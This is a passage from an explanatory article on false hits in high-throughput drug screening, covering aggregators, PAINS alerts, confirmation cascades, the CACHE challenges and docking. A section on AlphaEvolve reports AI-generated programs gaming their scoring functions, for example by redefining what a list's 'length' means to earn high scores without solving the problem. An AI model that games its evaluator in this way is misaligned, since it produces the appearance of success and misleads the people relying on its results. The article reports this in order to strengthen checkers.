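| Too weak | 550 | 3.4% |
| Fluorescent | 507 | 3.1% |
| Other problems | 33 | 0.2% |
| Competes reversibly for the active site | 146 | 0.9% |

(The published counts add up to three more than the total.)

Even the 146 compounds in the last row were not all inhibitors. The team tried to grow crystals of cruzain with some of them attached, but most of the images were too poor to show the compound. One compound survived a day in solution without cruzain but was gone after 40 minutes with it, because the enzyme cut it up. It belonged to a family of 88 compounds that slowed the test reaction by giving the enzyme something else to cut. Removing that family left 58 inhibitors, or 0.36% of the original hits.

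Aggregation and fluorescence account for 91% of the hits, but it would be too strong to say that 99% were artifacts. Some of the 550 weak compounds may really inhibit cruzain, but too weakly to be interesting. The 745 nonselective hits are also less certain than the table suggests, because the team sorted the remaining hits into families and tested only 199 representatives against papain, a related enzyme. A compound that blocks both enzymes may be reacting with their sulfur atoms. The chemical structures supported this explanation, but Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that the papain test doesn't prove it.

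If we count every compound the team rejected as a wrong one, only about 0.07% of the compounds screened were right. The screen accepted about 8% of the wrong compounds, so 99% of its hits were wrong. Removing the aggregators cut that false pass rate to about 0.9%, but 93% of the remaining hits were still wrong. The rate would have had to fall to about 0.07% for half the hits to be right.

Docking also helped here, because its errors had different causes. It often favored molecules bent into shapes they would hardly ever take in reality, a problem unrelated to aggregation or fluorescence. The team bought 19 compounds that had passed the first rounds of filtering and ranked in the top 1% by docking, and 11 remained after further tests for artifacts. But nine of those 11 came from the family that cruzain cuts up. These molecules fit the active site and slow the test reaction, so they could pass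 both methods without being the stable inhibitors the team wanted.

### Most of the false hits were repeatable

These screens produced false hits even though they were well run. Screeners rate a test with a score called Z′, which compares the gap between the readings for working and blocked enzyme with the scatter in those readings. A perfect score is 1. The cruzain test scored 0.93 with detergent and 0.78 without, both very good. But Z′ measures noise, so a high score doesn't rule out systematic errors.

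Direct retests also suggest that repeating the screen would have left most of the false hits in place. Feng and colleagues independently bought and retested 31 molecules from the β-lactamase library, and 29 matched the screen's classification of them as aggregators or non-aggregators. In the cruzain project, the NIH team retested 599 compounds, made up of the strongest inhibitors and some newly bought relatives, and every original hit among them was active again. Most of these hits were not aggregators, but they included reactive compounds that the team considered unsuitable.

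Hits in other screens have been less repeatable. *Novel scaffolds for inhibition of Cruzipain identified from high-throughput screening* describes a screen against essentially the same enzyme, in which only six of 15 hits gave consistent results the second time. Of the other nine, five failed to inhibit the enzyme and four appeared to speed it up. The second round used twice as much enzyme, which would weaken any aggregators, so some of the failures may not have been noise. In the CarD screen, 11 of 31 hits did not repeat. The team kept eight of the others as possible hits, and all eight turned out to be aggregators.

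### The cause that chemists had not expected

Before these screens, much of the work on false hits dealt with chemical reactivity and interference with the light signal. Babaoglu and colleagues suggested that most artifacts might come from the physical behavior of molecules. The grant application called the idea that reactive artifacts are rare a "provocative hypothesis". It proposed cruzain as a hard test because this enzyme has a reactive sulfur atom and should attract many more reactive compounds than β-lactamase does.

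Aggregators still outnumbered the nonselective, probably reactive hits by 19 to 1. The NIH team also reported that very few compounds with suspicious reactive groups were hits. The cruzain solution contained DTT, a protective chemical that can react with such compounds, which may have reduced the number of these hits.

The older worry about reactivity still had some basis, though. Of the 1,978 hits that were not aggregators, 745 were nonselective, the largest remaining group. A chemist who always adds detergent may therefore find that reactivity is a bigger problem than aggregation.

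### How far the two screens generalize

Two screens are a small sample, and these were similar. The same groups ran both, using purified enzymes and compound collections from the US National Institutes of Health. The screens were also designed to expose aggregation, so the researchers chose conditions in which aggregators could pass. A figure of 95% or 99% false hits shouldn't be applied to a screen that includes detergent from the start or uses much lower concentrations.

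Results vary widely in other screens. *Identifying SARS-CoV-2 antiviral compounds by screening for small molecule inhibitors* reports that only five of 27 inhibitors of an enzyme from the virus that causes COVID-19 kept similar strength when researchers added detergent. But the researchers also raised the level of ATP, the enzyme's fuel, 20-fold and changed other conditions, so aggregation may not explain all the losses. In the tuberculosis screen by Smiejkowska and colleagues, about two-thirds of the hits survived the first retest, but repeatable artifacts would have survived it too.

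Detergent has since become an ordinary precaution. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, which again used β-lactamase, reports measuring every inhibitor with detergent present. Hu and colleagues note that aggregates can also alter signaling in living cells. Screens on cells are harder to protect, because detergent can harm the cells. Shoichet suggests adding the blood protein albumin instead, which gives the aggregates something else to stick to.

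Aggregation depends heavily on the conditions, which limits the usefulness of a list of known aggregators. The NIH team found little correlation in compounds' sensitivity to detergent across enzymes and types of test. *Large-scale bioactivity analysis of the small-molecule assayed proteome* followed 1,185 aggregators from the β-lactamase screen through a large public database of other tests. They were hits only slightly more often than other compounds: 85% of the aggregators were active in fewer than 3.2% of their tests, and the corresponding figure for the other compounds was 2.7%.

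Compounds that aggregate into particles don't always produce false hits. *Aggregating Behavior of Phenolic Compounds* found compounds that aggregated without inhibiting enzymes indiscriminately. Earlier studies had missed such cases because they looked for particles only among compounds that were already hits. Aggregation may also hide a real inhibitor by leaving fewer single molecules free to reach the target.

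## Can a list of known warning signs remove the false hits?

Detergent exposes aggregators, but it requires an extra test. It would be easier to predict false hits from a molecule's structure. Drug companies' software had flagged reactive molecules since the 1990s, and in 2010 two chemists in Melbourne published a much longer list of warning signs that chemists still use. The list catches some false hits, but it misses many others and flags a lot of compounds that rarely cause them.

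### Where the alerts came from

Baell and Holloway developed the filters in *New Substructure Filters for Removal of Pan Assay Interference Compounds (PAINS)* because their institute was about to buy more compounds and wanted to avoid the kinds that had wasted its chemists' time. According to Monash Lens' *Phantom PAINS unmasked*, several chemists had spent up to three years trying to improve such compounds.

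They re-examined six earlier screens of the institute's library of 93,212 compounds. All six used a detection method called AlphaScreen to look for compounds that stop two proteins from binding to each other. One protein sits on a "donor" bead and its partner on an "acceptor" bead, so the beads stay close together when the proteins bind. Under light, the donor releases a short-lived, reactive form of oxygen, which makes a nearby acceptor glow. A compound dims the glow if it separates the proteins, but also if it absorbs the light, uses up the oxygen or reacts with the proteins.

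| Screens in which a compound was a hit | Compounds |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 73,164 |
| 1 | 12,077 |
| 2 | 4,689 |
| 3 | 1,220 |
| 4 | 915 |
| 5 | 785 |
| 6 | 362 |

On average, each screen accepted about 6% of the library. In total, 2,062 compounds hit four or more screens, whereas fewer than 20 would have if hits in different screens had been independent.

Some of those compounds could still be useful. One proven hit from the institute had also hit four of the six screens, and chemists later made it far more potent. Baell and Holloway therefore called a compound problematic only if it hit at least four screens and had a very strong effect, such as more than 85% inhibition in one of them. They acknowledged that the cutoff was somewhat arbitrary.

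They then looked for pieces that the problematic molecules had in common. A *substructure alert* is a pattern of atoms and bonds, and software flags any molecule that contains it, whatever the rest of the molecule looks like. For the library compounds containing each pattern, they divided the number that hit two or more screens by the number that hit none. The ratio was 11% for the whole library, 8% for compounds with an amide, a very common and harmless group, and 41% for compounds with a ring resembling rhodanine, which contains sulfur and nitrogen. They aimed for patterns with a ratio of at least 30% and kept revising them until the alerts covered every problematic compound.

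The 480 alerts together flagged 8,085 compounds, but the evidence behind them was uneven. Sixteen alerts accounted for 4,703 of the compounds, while 306 were each based on three compounds or fewer. Of the flagged compounds, 56% had hit at most one of the six screens, so most had caused little trouble even in the data used to write the alerts.

Baell and Holloway also tried the alerts on a screen that used a different detection method, based on polarized fluorescent light. Of 941 first hits, 198 passed a retest, and 50 of those also passed a test with another method. The alerts flagged 40 of the 50. Baell and Holloway inferred that most of these compounds probably react with proteins, which could produce a false hit in almost any biological test. That is plausible, but they did not show directly that the 40 hits were false.

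A newer library, which the team had filtered with an early version of the alerts, did much better in the same screen. It gave only 166 first hits, and 37 of them passed both further tests. But the team had screened it at half the concentration, so the filter may not explain all of the improvement.

### How flagged compounds behave in other screens

The list soon affected what chemists could publish. Monash Lens reports that the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry* began requiring authors to show that their compounds were not PAINS (pan-assay interference compounds). It also reports that nine journals later printed the same editorial warning about PAINS. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) still describes removing flagged compounds as common in early screening.

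In 2017, Capuzzi, Muratov and Tropsha checked the alerts against PubChem, a public database of screening results. They found that 97% of flagged compounds were rarely hits even in AlphaScreen tests of protein binding, the kind of test Baell and Holloway had used to derive the alerts. Some flagged compounds were never active despite a great many tests.

*How Frequently Are Pan-Assay Interference Compounds Active?* (Jasial, Hu and Bajorath, 2017) examined more than 23,000 compounds that had known warning signs and long test records. The typical compound had been a hit only two to five times in hundreds of tests. A small minority caused most of the trouble, and the same warning sign often appeared both in compounds that hit constantly and in compounds that never hit.

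*Activity profiles of analog series containing pan assay interference compounds* (Gilberg, Stumpfe and Bajorath, 2017) describes two families of molecules that contain the same rhodanine piece. The families had gone through more than 300 tests, nearly all of them the same. Members of one family were active in at most one test, while members of the other were active in six to eight. The alert can't be used to distinguish these families because it doesn't take the rest of the molecule into account.

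The alerts still carry some information. In Gilberg and colleagues' data, 39% of flagged compounds were active in more than 1% of their tests, compared with about a quarter of all compounds. *Large-scale bioactivity analysis of the small-molecule assayed proteome* also found that flagged compounds were somewhat more active across tests than unflagged ones.

*A Cell-Free Fluorometric High-Throughput Screen for Inhibitors of Rtt109-Catalyzed Histone Acetylation* describes a single fluorescence screen in which the difference was larger. The alerts flagged 6% of the library but 24% of the 1,587 hits, so a flagged compound was about five times as likely to be a hit as an unflagged one. Even so, only 3% of the flagged compounds were hits, which is compatible with the PubChem results. A flag is little reason to suspect a compound in a library, but it is a better reason once that compound has turned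 up as a hit.

Three-quarters of the hits in that screen had no alert. Suppose 90% of the hits were false, including every one with an alert. After throwing out all the hits with alerts, 87% of the rest would still have been false.

Hit counts are an imperfect guide to interference. A compound may be active in many tests because it binds to many proteins, and one with only two hits may have been a false hit both times. *Towards a systematic assessment of assay interference* found more than 6,000 families of related compounds with high hit rates, and over 5,000 of these families contained no known interference candidates. Some may be artifacts that nobody has put on a list, and others may be genuinely active against several targets.

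### The drugs that a strict filter would reject

Baell and Holloway's alerts flagged 5.0% of one collection of 1,808 marketed drugs and 6.5% of another of 743, including the antidepressant amitriptyline. Capuzzi and his coauthors counted 87 flagged drugs among those approved in the United States. *Essential Medicinal Chemistry of Essential Medicines* found 12 among the World Health Organization's essential medicines, about 3% of those it checked. In 2018, Baell and a colleague published a shorter list of 13 well-established classes, but all 12 medicines belong to classes on that list, so it would still flag them.

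Hu and colleagues, who include Baell, reply that these drugs are poor evidence for trusting flagged hits from a screen. Researchers found the drugs because they had strong effects in tests that didn't assume a particular target, and took years or even decades to work out how they act. A weak hit against a single purified protein lacks that evidence.

The defenders also say they never intended the use that critics attack. Baell and Holloway considered only about ten classes well enough supported to call PAINS, and described dozens of others as merely possible. They suggested using the alerts to decide which hits to pursue first. Jasial and colleagues call them first alerts that require follow-up, and the Chemical Probes Portal's *Toxicophores and PAINS Alerts* treats them as potential warnings to take into account. Among the critics, Capuzzi and colleagues recommend determining whether a flagged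 hit is real with orthogonal experiments, which test for the same activity by a different method. The two sides therefore largely agree about what to do with a flagged hit.

They disagree more about how people use the list in practice. When Baell and Holloway bought their next library, they excluded flagged compounds without testing them. That seems reasonable to me only because a buyer can easily choose another compound. Rejecting a hit that has already passed several tests is a much greater loss, because there may be only a few real hits.

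### Predictors trained on counter-screens

Baell and Holloway had to infer interference from how often a compound was a hit. David, Walsh and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Compounds That Interfere with High‐Throughput Screening Assay Technologies*, used more direct evidence from counter-screens, which leave out the target protein. The drug company AstraZeneca had run a counter-screen for 36 of its 432 screens with three detection technologies. David and colleagues assumed that any hit still active in the counter-screen was interfering with the detection method.

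The PAINS alerts flagged only 9% of the interfering compounds in AlphaScreen tests, and 1.5% in tests with two fluorescence methods. These figures may understate how well the alerts work, because AstraZeneca might already have removed some of the worst classes from its collection. The counter-screen also leaves out the target, so it can't detect a compound that reacts only with that target, and Baell and Holloway suspected that reactions with proteins were the main problem.

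David and colleagues then trained a *random forest*, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the counter-screen results from a molecule's structure. It caught at least 90% of the interfering compounds that had also appeared in its training data from other screens. Among compounds it had never seen, it caught 36% of the interfering ones, and only 46% of the compounds it flagged really interfered. This was still much better than the alerts, which caught 4% in the same comparison.

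They also tried a statistical score that ignores structure and flags compounds that have been hits suspiciously often. It needed about 10 previous tests per compound to beat the random forest in two of the technologies, and about 30 in the third. It can't assess untested molecules, so it is useless for molecules an AI system has just designed.

Newer predictors have the same shortage of measured examples. Palmacci, Nahal and colleagues (2025), in *E-GuARD*, started with about 5,100 compounds that another team had tested for four kinds of interference. They trained a model, used it to guide an AI generator towards molecules likely to interfere, and added some of those molecules to the training data with the model's own predictions as labels. This improved accuracy on real compounds kept out of training, but the best score was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

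In *Machine Learning Assisted Hit Prioritization for High Throughput Screening in Drug Discovery*, Boldini, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) prioritize hits without a catalog of known interference mechanisms. They train a model on the screen's own results and measure how much each compound influences the training, which helps separate likely artifacts from real hits. They report that this worked for several kinds of interference, so it could help with a mechanism that is missing from every list. A chemist would still have to test the hits it ranks highly.

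### A list of known tricks for an AI search

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly and grades each version with a scoring function it cannot edit. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments.

The programs often got high scores without solving the problem. One mathematician reported that a program had defined a new kind of list and changed what its "length" meant. Earlier programs had returned an unexpected type of data that caused the scoring function to give a high score.

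The developers wrote the common exploits into a prompt for a "critique agent", a language model that reads an experiment's setup and warns of likely loopholes before the run begins. Bäuerle and colleagues found the agent effective at identifying common exploits, but new ones still often appeared during the run. One user said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." The mathematicians learned to start with a short run, look at its results, fix the scoring function and start again.

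This is useful evidence from people working on real problems, but the study didn't count how many exploits the critique caught or missed, or compare experiments with and without it. Bäuerle and colleagues also built the tool they describe, and they acknowledge that the evidence for its effectiveness is limited.

Unlike a PAINS filter, the critique agent examines the checker instead of the candidates. If it finds a loophole and the user closes it, no program can use that loophole. A PAINS filter leaves the screen as vulnerable as before, so it has to flag each bad compound separately.

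### Why new flaws get through

Both lists describe past cases, so they can include only flaws that someone had noticed. Baell and Holloway warned that their alerts, based on compounds bought in 2003, might miss new chemistry. They had also removed many reactive groups from that library beforehand, so they could not learn from their screens how those groups behave.

Whether a candidate is flawed also depends on the checker. A compound that absorbs red light can spoil a test that measures red light but have no effect on one that measures blue light. David and colleagues therefore recommend separate filters for each detection technology, updated as new results arrive. This problem is harder for AlphaEvolve users, who write a new scoring function for each task and may introduce a loophole that no earlier experiment had.

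AlphaEvolve also builds on whatever scores well, so closing the known loopholes doesn't stop it from developing programs that exploit unknown ones. AI systems that design molecules can have the same problem. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* warns that a generator rewarded only for a predicted property may produce molecules with known warning signs unless its designers penalize those signs. Such a penalty would remove the listed patterns, but it wouldn't steer the generator away from interference that the list doesn't cover.

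Lists are still worth having because they take little effort to use and the old flaws keep coming back. They can also help test the checker. Hu and colleagues assembled 103 compounds known to interfere in different ways, including aggregators, reactive molecules, metal salts and cell poisons, for chemists to run through a new test before a large screen. A hundred ordinary compounds would almost certainly contain no real hit, so if several of the 103 pass, the chemists learn which kinds of interference their test is vulnerable to. Programmers can likewise run known cheats through a scoring function before a search begins.

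## How do chemists confirm a hit, and what does each step remove?

Chemists test a hit again in several different ways, because a warning sign in a molecule's structure can't settle whether the hit is real. They usually run quick, cheap tests on all the hits first and save the slow, expensive ones for the few that remain. This sequence is called a *confirmation cascade*.

*Discovery and Mechanistic Characterization of Selective Inhibitors of H2S-producing Enzyme* (Hanaoka, Sasakura and colleagues, 2017) reports a screen for compounds that block 3MST, an enzyme that makes the gas hydrogen sulfide, with counts at each stage. The researchers mixed each compound with the enzyme, the chemicals the enzyme works on, and a dye that glows when it meets the gas, so a dim well suggested a blocked enzyme. They counted any compound that cut the signal by more than 13% as a hit.

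| Step | Compounds left |
| --- | --- |
| Library | 174,118 |
| First screen, at one concentration | 2,417 |
| Retest | 917 |
| Counter-screen without the enzyme | 146 |
| Dose-response test | 9 |
| Further checks for chemical interference | 4 |
| Orthogonal test by gas chromatography | 4 |

One of the four survivors, compound 3, turned out to be the most selective for 3MST.

### Retest

The team first ran the same test again on all 2,417 hits, and 62% failed. Repeating a test changes only the random error, so it removes flukes but not artifacts.

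*A Cell-Free Fluorometric High-Throughput Screen for Inhibitors of Rtt109-Catalyzed Histone Acetylation* describes a screen of 225,703 compounds in which a hit was any compound that scored more than three standard deviations above average. If random error follows a normal curve, about 0.13% of inactive compounds would score that high by luck, or about 300 in this library. Fewer than one would be expected to do so again on a retest. In *Nuisance compounds in cellular assays*, Dahlin, Auld and colleagues call hits that disappear on a retest "statistical" false positives and those that interfere with the detection method "technical" ones.

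Some measurement errors can also repeat. In the Rtt109 screen, apparent inhibition fell by about one standard deviation from the top row of each plate to the bottom, perhaps because of how the plates sat in the oven. A retest in the same well could repeat this error, so it is safer to retest the compound in a different position on the plate.

Chemists retest hits first because the reagents and robots are already set up, and retesting can greatly shorten the list. A good test typically confirms more than 70% of its hits, according to Hadian, Schorpp and Gul (2015) in *The importance of adequately triaging hits from HTS campaigns*. The 3MST screen confirmed only 38%, probably in part because its 13% cutoff was so low.

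### Counter-screen

For their *counter-screen*, Hanaoka and colleagues left out the enzyme and looked for compounds that reacted with the chemicals it works on. Only 146 of the 917 repeatable hits passed. Later, they released hydrogen sulfide from a different chemical, again without the enzyme. Three compounds that had passed the counter-screen seemed to react with the gas, a reaction the counter-screen did not test for.

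In screens for compounds that separate two proteins, chemists can retest the hits on a dummy that replaces the proteins. *A high-content AlphaScreen™ identifies E6-specific small molecule inhibitors* describes a dummy made of only the two chemical tags that attach the proteins to the detection beads. About half of the hits disrupted the dummy too easily to count as selective.

An aggregator may pass a counter-screen that has no enzyme for it to trap, so chemists test for aggregation separately. They run counter-screens early because these tests are often simple versions of the original, and because there is little point in measuring the strength of a compound that only reacts with the reagents.

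### Dose-response curve

Hanaoka and colleagues then tested the 146 remaining compounds at five concentrations, from 0.25 to 30 micromolar. A real inhibitor should slow the enzyme more as its concentration rises, until the enzyme stops. Only nine compounds did. The test removes leftover flukes and very weak compounds, and it measures the strength of the others, usually as the concentration that halves the enzyme's activity.

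According to Rothenaigner and Hadian (2021), an unusually steep or bell-shaped dose-response curve may point to aggregation, poor solubility or toxicity. But they also warn that artifacts can produce convincing curves. A colored compound absorbs more light at higher doses, just as a real inhibitor blocks more enzyme.

This test needs several wells per compound, so many chemists run it after the retest and counter-screen, but Rothenaigner and Hadian put it first. If every compound must pass every test and the verdicts don't depend on the order, the same compounds survive either way, and the order affects only the cost of testing.

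### Orthogonal assay

Hanaoka and colleagues had so far detected hydrogen sulfide with only one dye. For an *orthogonal assay*, they measured the gas directly by gas chromatography, which separates the chemicals in a sample. All four remaining compounds still blocked at least 80% of hydrogen sulfide production.

The Rtt109 team had discarded compounds with suspicious structures, run a counter-screen, measured dose-response curves and bought fresh samples. Repeat measurements of the remaining compounds' strength gave similar results, and nearly all of them passed the counter-screen again. The original test had detected a by-product of the enzyme's reaction, so the team then used antibodies to look for the product itself, a chemical mark on proteins called histones. Only six of 54 compounds clearly reduced the mark. A third method, which tracked the mark with a radioactive label, confirmed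 three. Some of the 48 that failed the antibody test may have been real inhibitors too weak for it to detect, but many were probably artifacts that had passed every earlier check.

In *Rescue of mutant gonadotropin-releasing hormone receptor function independent of cognate receptor activity*, a retest confirmed 35% of 4,809 hits, and an orthogonal assay confirmed 17% of the same hits. The two tests used different cutoffs and may have differed in sensitivity, so the gap doesn't measure the number of artifacts exactly.

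Chemists usually run an orthogonal assay late because they have to develop a new test, often one too slow for thousands of compounds.

### Direct measurement of binding

These tests all measure what the enzyme produces, but chemists can also measure whether a compound binds to it. Hanaoka and colleagues mixed compound 3 with 3MST and measured the heat that binding released. They calculated that the compound would occupy half of the enzyme at about 0.5 micromolar. They detected no heat when the enzyme lacked an extra sulfur atom that it picks up partway through its reaction, and a crystal structure showed the compound next to that atom. An artifact would be unlikely to make two such different methods agree.

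Binding tests remove compounds that change the signal without binding to the target. Compounds that stick to proteins indiscriminately can still pass, and Dahlin and colleagues note that typical nuisance compounds can too. Binding also doesn't prove that a compound changes what the protein does.

*A pragmatic approach to hit validation following biochemical high-throughput screening* (Martin, Rigoreau and McLoughlin, 2017) calls crystallography the gold standard for showing that a compound binds its target. But crystallography doesn't measure how tightly the compound binds, and some proteins are very hard to crystallize. Measuring heat uses a lot of protein. Chemists therefore tend to save both methods for a handful of compounds.

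### A fresh sample and close analogs

When the Rtt109 team bought solid samples of its remaining hits, only about half had measurable activity. Retesting with a fresh sample can remove hits caused by degraded or mislabeled compounds, but not hits where the correct molecule interferes with the test.

A new sample may contain the same impurity as the old one if the supplier made both the same way. Martin and colleagues report that residue from a common purification column has caused false hits. They recommend making the compound again, purifying it by another method and checking its structure and purity. Chemists often leave this until late because it can take a lot of work for each compound.

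Finally, chemists test *analogs*, molecules with small changes to the original structure. If a hit is real, some of its analogs should also work, and there should be a plausible chemical reason why some changes strengthen the effect and others weaken it. Three of the four 3MST survivors, including compound 3, shared the same core. Testing analogs makes it less likely that a result depends on one bad sample or one odd molecule.

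Testing related molecules can't rule out an artifact that the whole family shares. Rothenaigner and Hadian describe "structure–interference relationships", in which changes to a molecule alter its interference in a convincing pattern. Buying or making a new set of molecules costs money, so chemists usually do it after the hit has passed other tests.

### When are two checks really different?

The checker in the earlier example accepted 90 right hits and 198 wrong ones. Suppose a second check accepts 80% of right hits and 5% of wrong ones. If its errors are independent of the first check's, 72 right and about 10 wrong hits remain, so 12% of the remaining hits are wrong.

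Now suppose half of the wrong hits passed because of a flaw that both checks share. All 99 of these pass again, along with about five of the other 99. That leaves 104 wrong hits, which make up 59% of the list.

If *s* is the share of wrong hits that exploit a shared flaw, and *f*₂ is the second check's false pass rate on the other wrong hits, then 198[*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*₂] wrong hits remain.

| Wrong hits that exploit a shared flaw | Right hits left | Wrong hits left | Share of hits that are false |
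| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72 | 10 | 12% |
| 5% | 72 | 19 | 21% |
| 50% | 72 | 104 | 59% |
| All | 72 | 198 | 73% |

Even a 5% overlap nearly doubles the number of wrong hits. When the overlap is 50%, making the second check stricter barely helps, because reducing *f*₂ to zero lowers the false share only from 59% to 58%. With complete overlap, the second check raises the false share above the original 69%, because it removes a fifth of the right hits and none of the wrong ones. Retesting a list of pure artifacts also removes none of the wrong hits.

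A second check is orthogonal to the first if it tests for the same property and a wrong candidate's chance of passing it doesn't depend on whether that candidate passed the first. Using a different instrument isn't enough. For example, an aggregator really does stop an enzyme, so a dye and gas chromatography would both detect less hydrogen sulfide.

Martin and colleagues had a similar problem with hits against the enzyme PFKFB3. Their orthogonal assay showed nothing wrong with the compounds. But when they checked the steepness of the dose-response curves and compared results at two enzyme concentrations, one family of compounds clearly behaved better than the others.

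Chemists rarely know *s*, because they would need to know which hits are wrong. They could roughly estimate it by running known artifacts, such as the 103 compounds that Hu and colleagues collected, through both checks and counting how many pass both.

### The CACHE challenges

The teams described so far mostly checked their own hits. The CACHE challenges (Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments) separate prediction from testing. About two dozen teams each choose up to 100 purchasable compounds that they predict will bind to a particular protein, using any computational methods they like. In the early challenges, a laboratory in Toronto tested all the compounds in the same way, and a committee of industry scientists judged the evidence.

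*CACHE Challenge #1* (Li, Ackloo and colleagues, 2024) reports a search for compounds that bind to one part of LRRK2, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease. No one had previously reported a compound that bound to this part. The laboratory fixed the protein to a chip and measured how much of each compound stuck to it, a method called *surface plasmon resonance*. Of 1,955 compounds, 440 gave a plausible signal and went on to a dose-response test, and 73 passed that test.

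Many of the 73 compounds looked unconvincing. Thirty-seven showed signs of poor solubility, 17 compounds also bound to an unrelated protein, and only two of the 11 that the laboratory tested by another method, fluorine NMR, bound to the target. The organizers still advanced all 73 because they had designed the first round to avoid losing real hits and the second to remove false ones.

In the second round, the teams chose 714 analogs of 42 of the hits. Thirty-one of the analogs bound with the required strength, and the committee considered seven families convincing because a second method had also detected binding. Some of the others may also be real, since fluorine NMR works only on molecules that contain fluorine.

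| | Challenge 1 | Challenge 2 | Challenge 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted compounds tested | 1,955 | 1,957 | 1,739 |
| Advanced to the second round | 73 | 46 | 28 |
| Analogs tested | 714 | 618 | 296 |

CACHE reports that teams in its second challenge, which targeted a coronavirus enzyme, found over a dozen families of compounds with measurable binding, five of them more promising. Steinmann Group's *CACHE Challenge #2* (2025), from one of the teams, gives an overall hit rate of 0.7%, or about 14 compounds.

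The CACHE organizers had planned to use an enzyme activity test as an orthogonal assay, but its results hardly correlated with binding, so they did not use it to confirm hits. A compound may bind to the chosen groove without stopping the enzyme, so failing the activity test didn't show that the binding was false.

Computed predictions were a poor first check in these challenges. In the first, 96% of the chosen compounds did not show binding of the required strength. The organizers also sent the teams the full list of 1,955 compounds without the results and asked which were active. According to CACHE, the teams' picks were not significantly enriched in the most promising compounds. However, the targets were difficult, and the teams had little or no earlier binding data for the first two.

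Later results have been mixed. The fourth CACHE challenge yielded one clearly new compound with strong experimental support and another that resembled known compounds. The other candidates were inactive or not firmly confirmed.

### Real hits that the cascade loses

Every check rejects some real hits, and the losses compound. If each of five independent checks accepts 90% of the real hits, only 59% survive all five. If each accepts 80%, only 33% survive. A series of checks can therefore produce a list with very few false hits but lose most of the real ones.

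Most teams can't count these losses because they don't examine the compounds they reject. The third CACHE challenge, which Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues (2026) describe in *CACHE Challenge #3*, was an exception. It began with a fluorescence test of all 1,739 compounds, then sent 302 on to a short dose-response test, 166 to a binding test on a chip and 28 to the second round.

Separately, researchers soaked all 1,739 compounds into crystals of the target protein, and 44 appeared in the resulting structures. The cascade had missed half of them. Most of the missed compounds probably bound too weakly for the other tests to detect, so missing them may not have mattered much. Repeating the binding test on all 44 identified three of the missed compounds as hits, but the organizers had no time to include them in the second round.

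If the organizers of the first challenge had required every compound to pass fluorine NMR in the first round, they would have lost five of the seven families that were convincing in the second. The two compounds that did pass both led to convincing families. One of the other five families began with a compound that dissolved poorly and showed signs of aggregation. An analog with an added fluorine atom dissolved properly, bound about twice as tightly and passed the NMR test.

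Analogs can help confirm a hit only if chemists can get suitable ones. The most original hit of the third challenge remains uncertain because the compounds its team chose for the second round were not closely related to it.

Confirming hits can take a lot of work even when it goes well. Drawing on more than 40 screens against cancer targets, Martin and colleagues write that about 1,000 first hits typically shrink to two or three families of a handful of compounds each. The cost of the experiments limits the CACHE challenges to 25 teams.

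### Artifacts that reach the literature

Despite these checks, some artifacts end up in journals, where other researchers may take them for real. Dahlin and colleagues describe several cases, but they chose them as warnings, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. One is curcumin, a compound found in turmeric. Research on it has received more than $150 million from the US National Institutes of Health, yet Dahlin and colleagues say it is still not recommended as a drug or a research tool.

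Another compound, PTC-124, came from a search for drugs that help cells read past a faulty stop signal in a gene. The test detected this with luciferase, an enzyme that produces light. But PTC-124 stabilizes luciferase itself, which can also increase the light. Dahlin and colleagues think chemists probably used this test to improve the compound too, so they may have strengthened the artifact. Researchers have disputed how the compound works.

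The compound remodelin shows how several tests can share a weakness. A team found that remodelin changed the shape of cell nuclei and attributed the effect to an enzyme called NAT10. It inhibited NAT10 in a test tube at micromolar concentrations and bound to the enzyme in another experiment, but it also bound to more than 50 other proteins. A later study found that remodelin did not affect NAT10's chemical activity on RNA in cells. A compound that binds to many proteins could have passed all of the original tests without working through NAT10.

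## What happened when computer screens grew to billions of molecules?

GSK's screen for *Shigella* tested 1.65 million compounds. Chemical suppliers can now offer far more than any robot could test, because they make most of their molecules only to order. The number of molecules a chemist could readily buy grew from about 3.5 million in 2016 to over 29 billion by 2023, and *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* now puts it at close to 100 billion.

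Chemists search these catalogs by docking, the computer method that Brian Shoichet's group had tried on β-lactamase and cruzain. Docking has always produced many false hits. When the libraries reached a billion molecules, the group found another kind of false hit that had been rare in small screens. These molecules got some of the best scores in the library because the program had made a gross error about them.

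### How docking scores a molecule

A docking program starts from the three-dimensional structure of a protein. It tries many shapes of a molecule in many positions in the protein's pocket. For each placement, it adds up the attraction between opposite charges, the closeness of the fit and a penalty for pulling the molecule out of the surrounding water. The best total becomes the molecule's score. Chemists then look through the top-scoring molecules, order a few dozen or a few hundred and test them in the laboratory.

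According to *Virtual Screening in Search for a Chemical Probe for Angiotensin-Converting Enzyme 2*, a program can spend little more than a second on each molecule if a moderately sized computer cluster is to get through a billion of them. That is too little time for the detail that an accurate prediction would need. One of the screens by Shoichet's group took about two seconds per molecule and needed 740,000 hours of processor time, or about a month on 1,000 processors. Scores also often leave out entropy, which includes the freedom of movement that a molecule loses when it binds, according to *Ten quick tips to perform meaningful and reproducible molecular docking calculations*.

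Docking is therefore a quick first check, and the laboratory test is closer to ground truth. In docking papers, the "hit rate" usually means the share of tested molecules that worked in the laboratory. A hit rate of 20% means 80% of the molecules the chemists chose to test were false discoveries, or at least too weak to detect.

### The best scores were mostly errors

Shoichet's group docked 344 million molecules against the dopamine receptor D4, about 1.3 billion against the σ2 receptor, and about 1.6 billion against the serotonin receptor 5-HT2A. To see the effect of library size, they drew random subsets of the results, from 100,000 molecules up to a billion, and compared the 5,000 best-scoring molecules in each. Every tenfold increase in size improved the scores by roughly the same amount, with no sign of leveling off.

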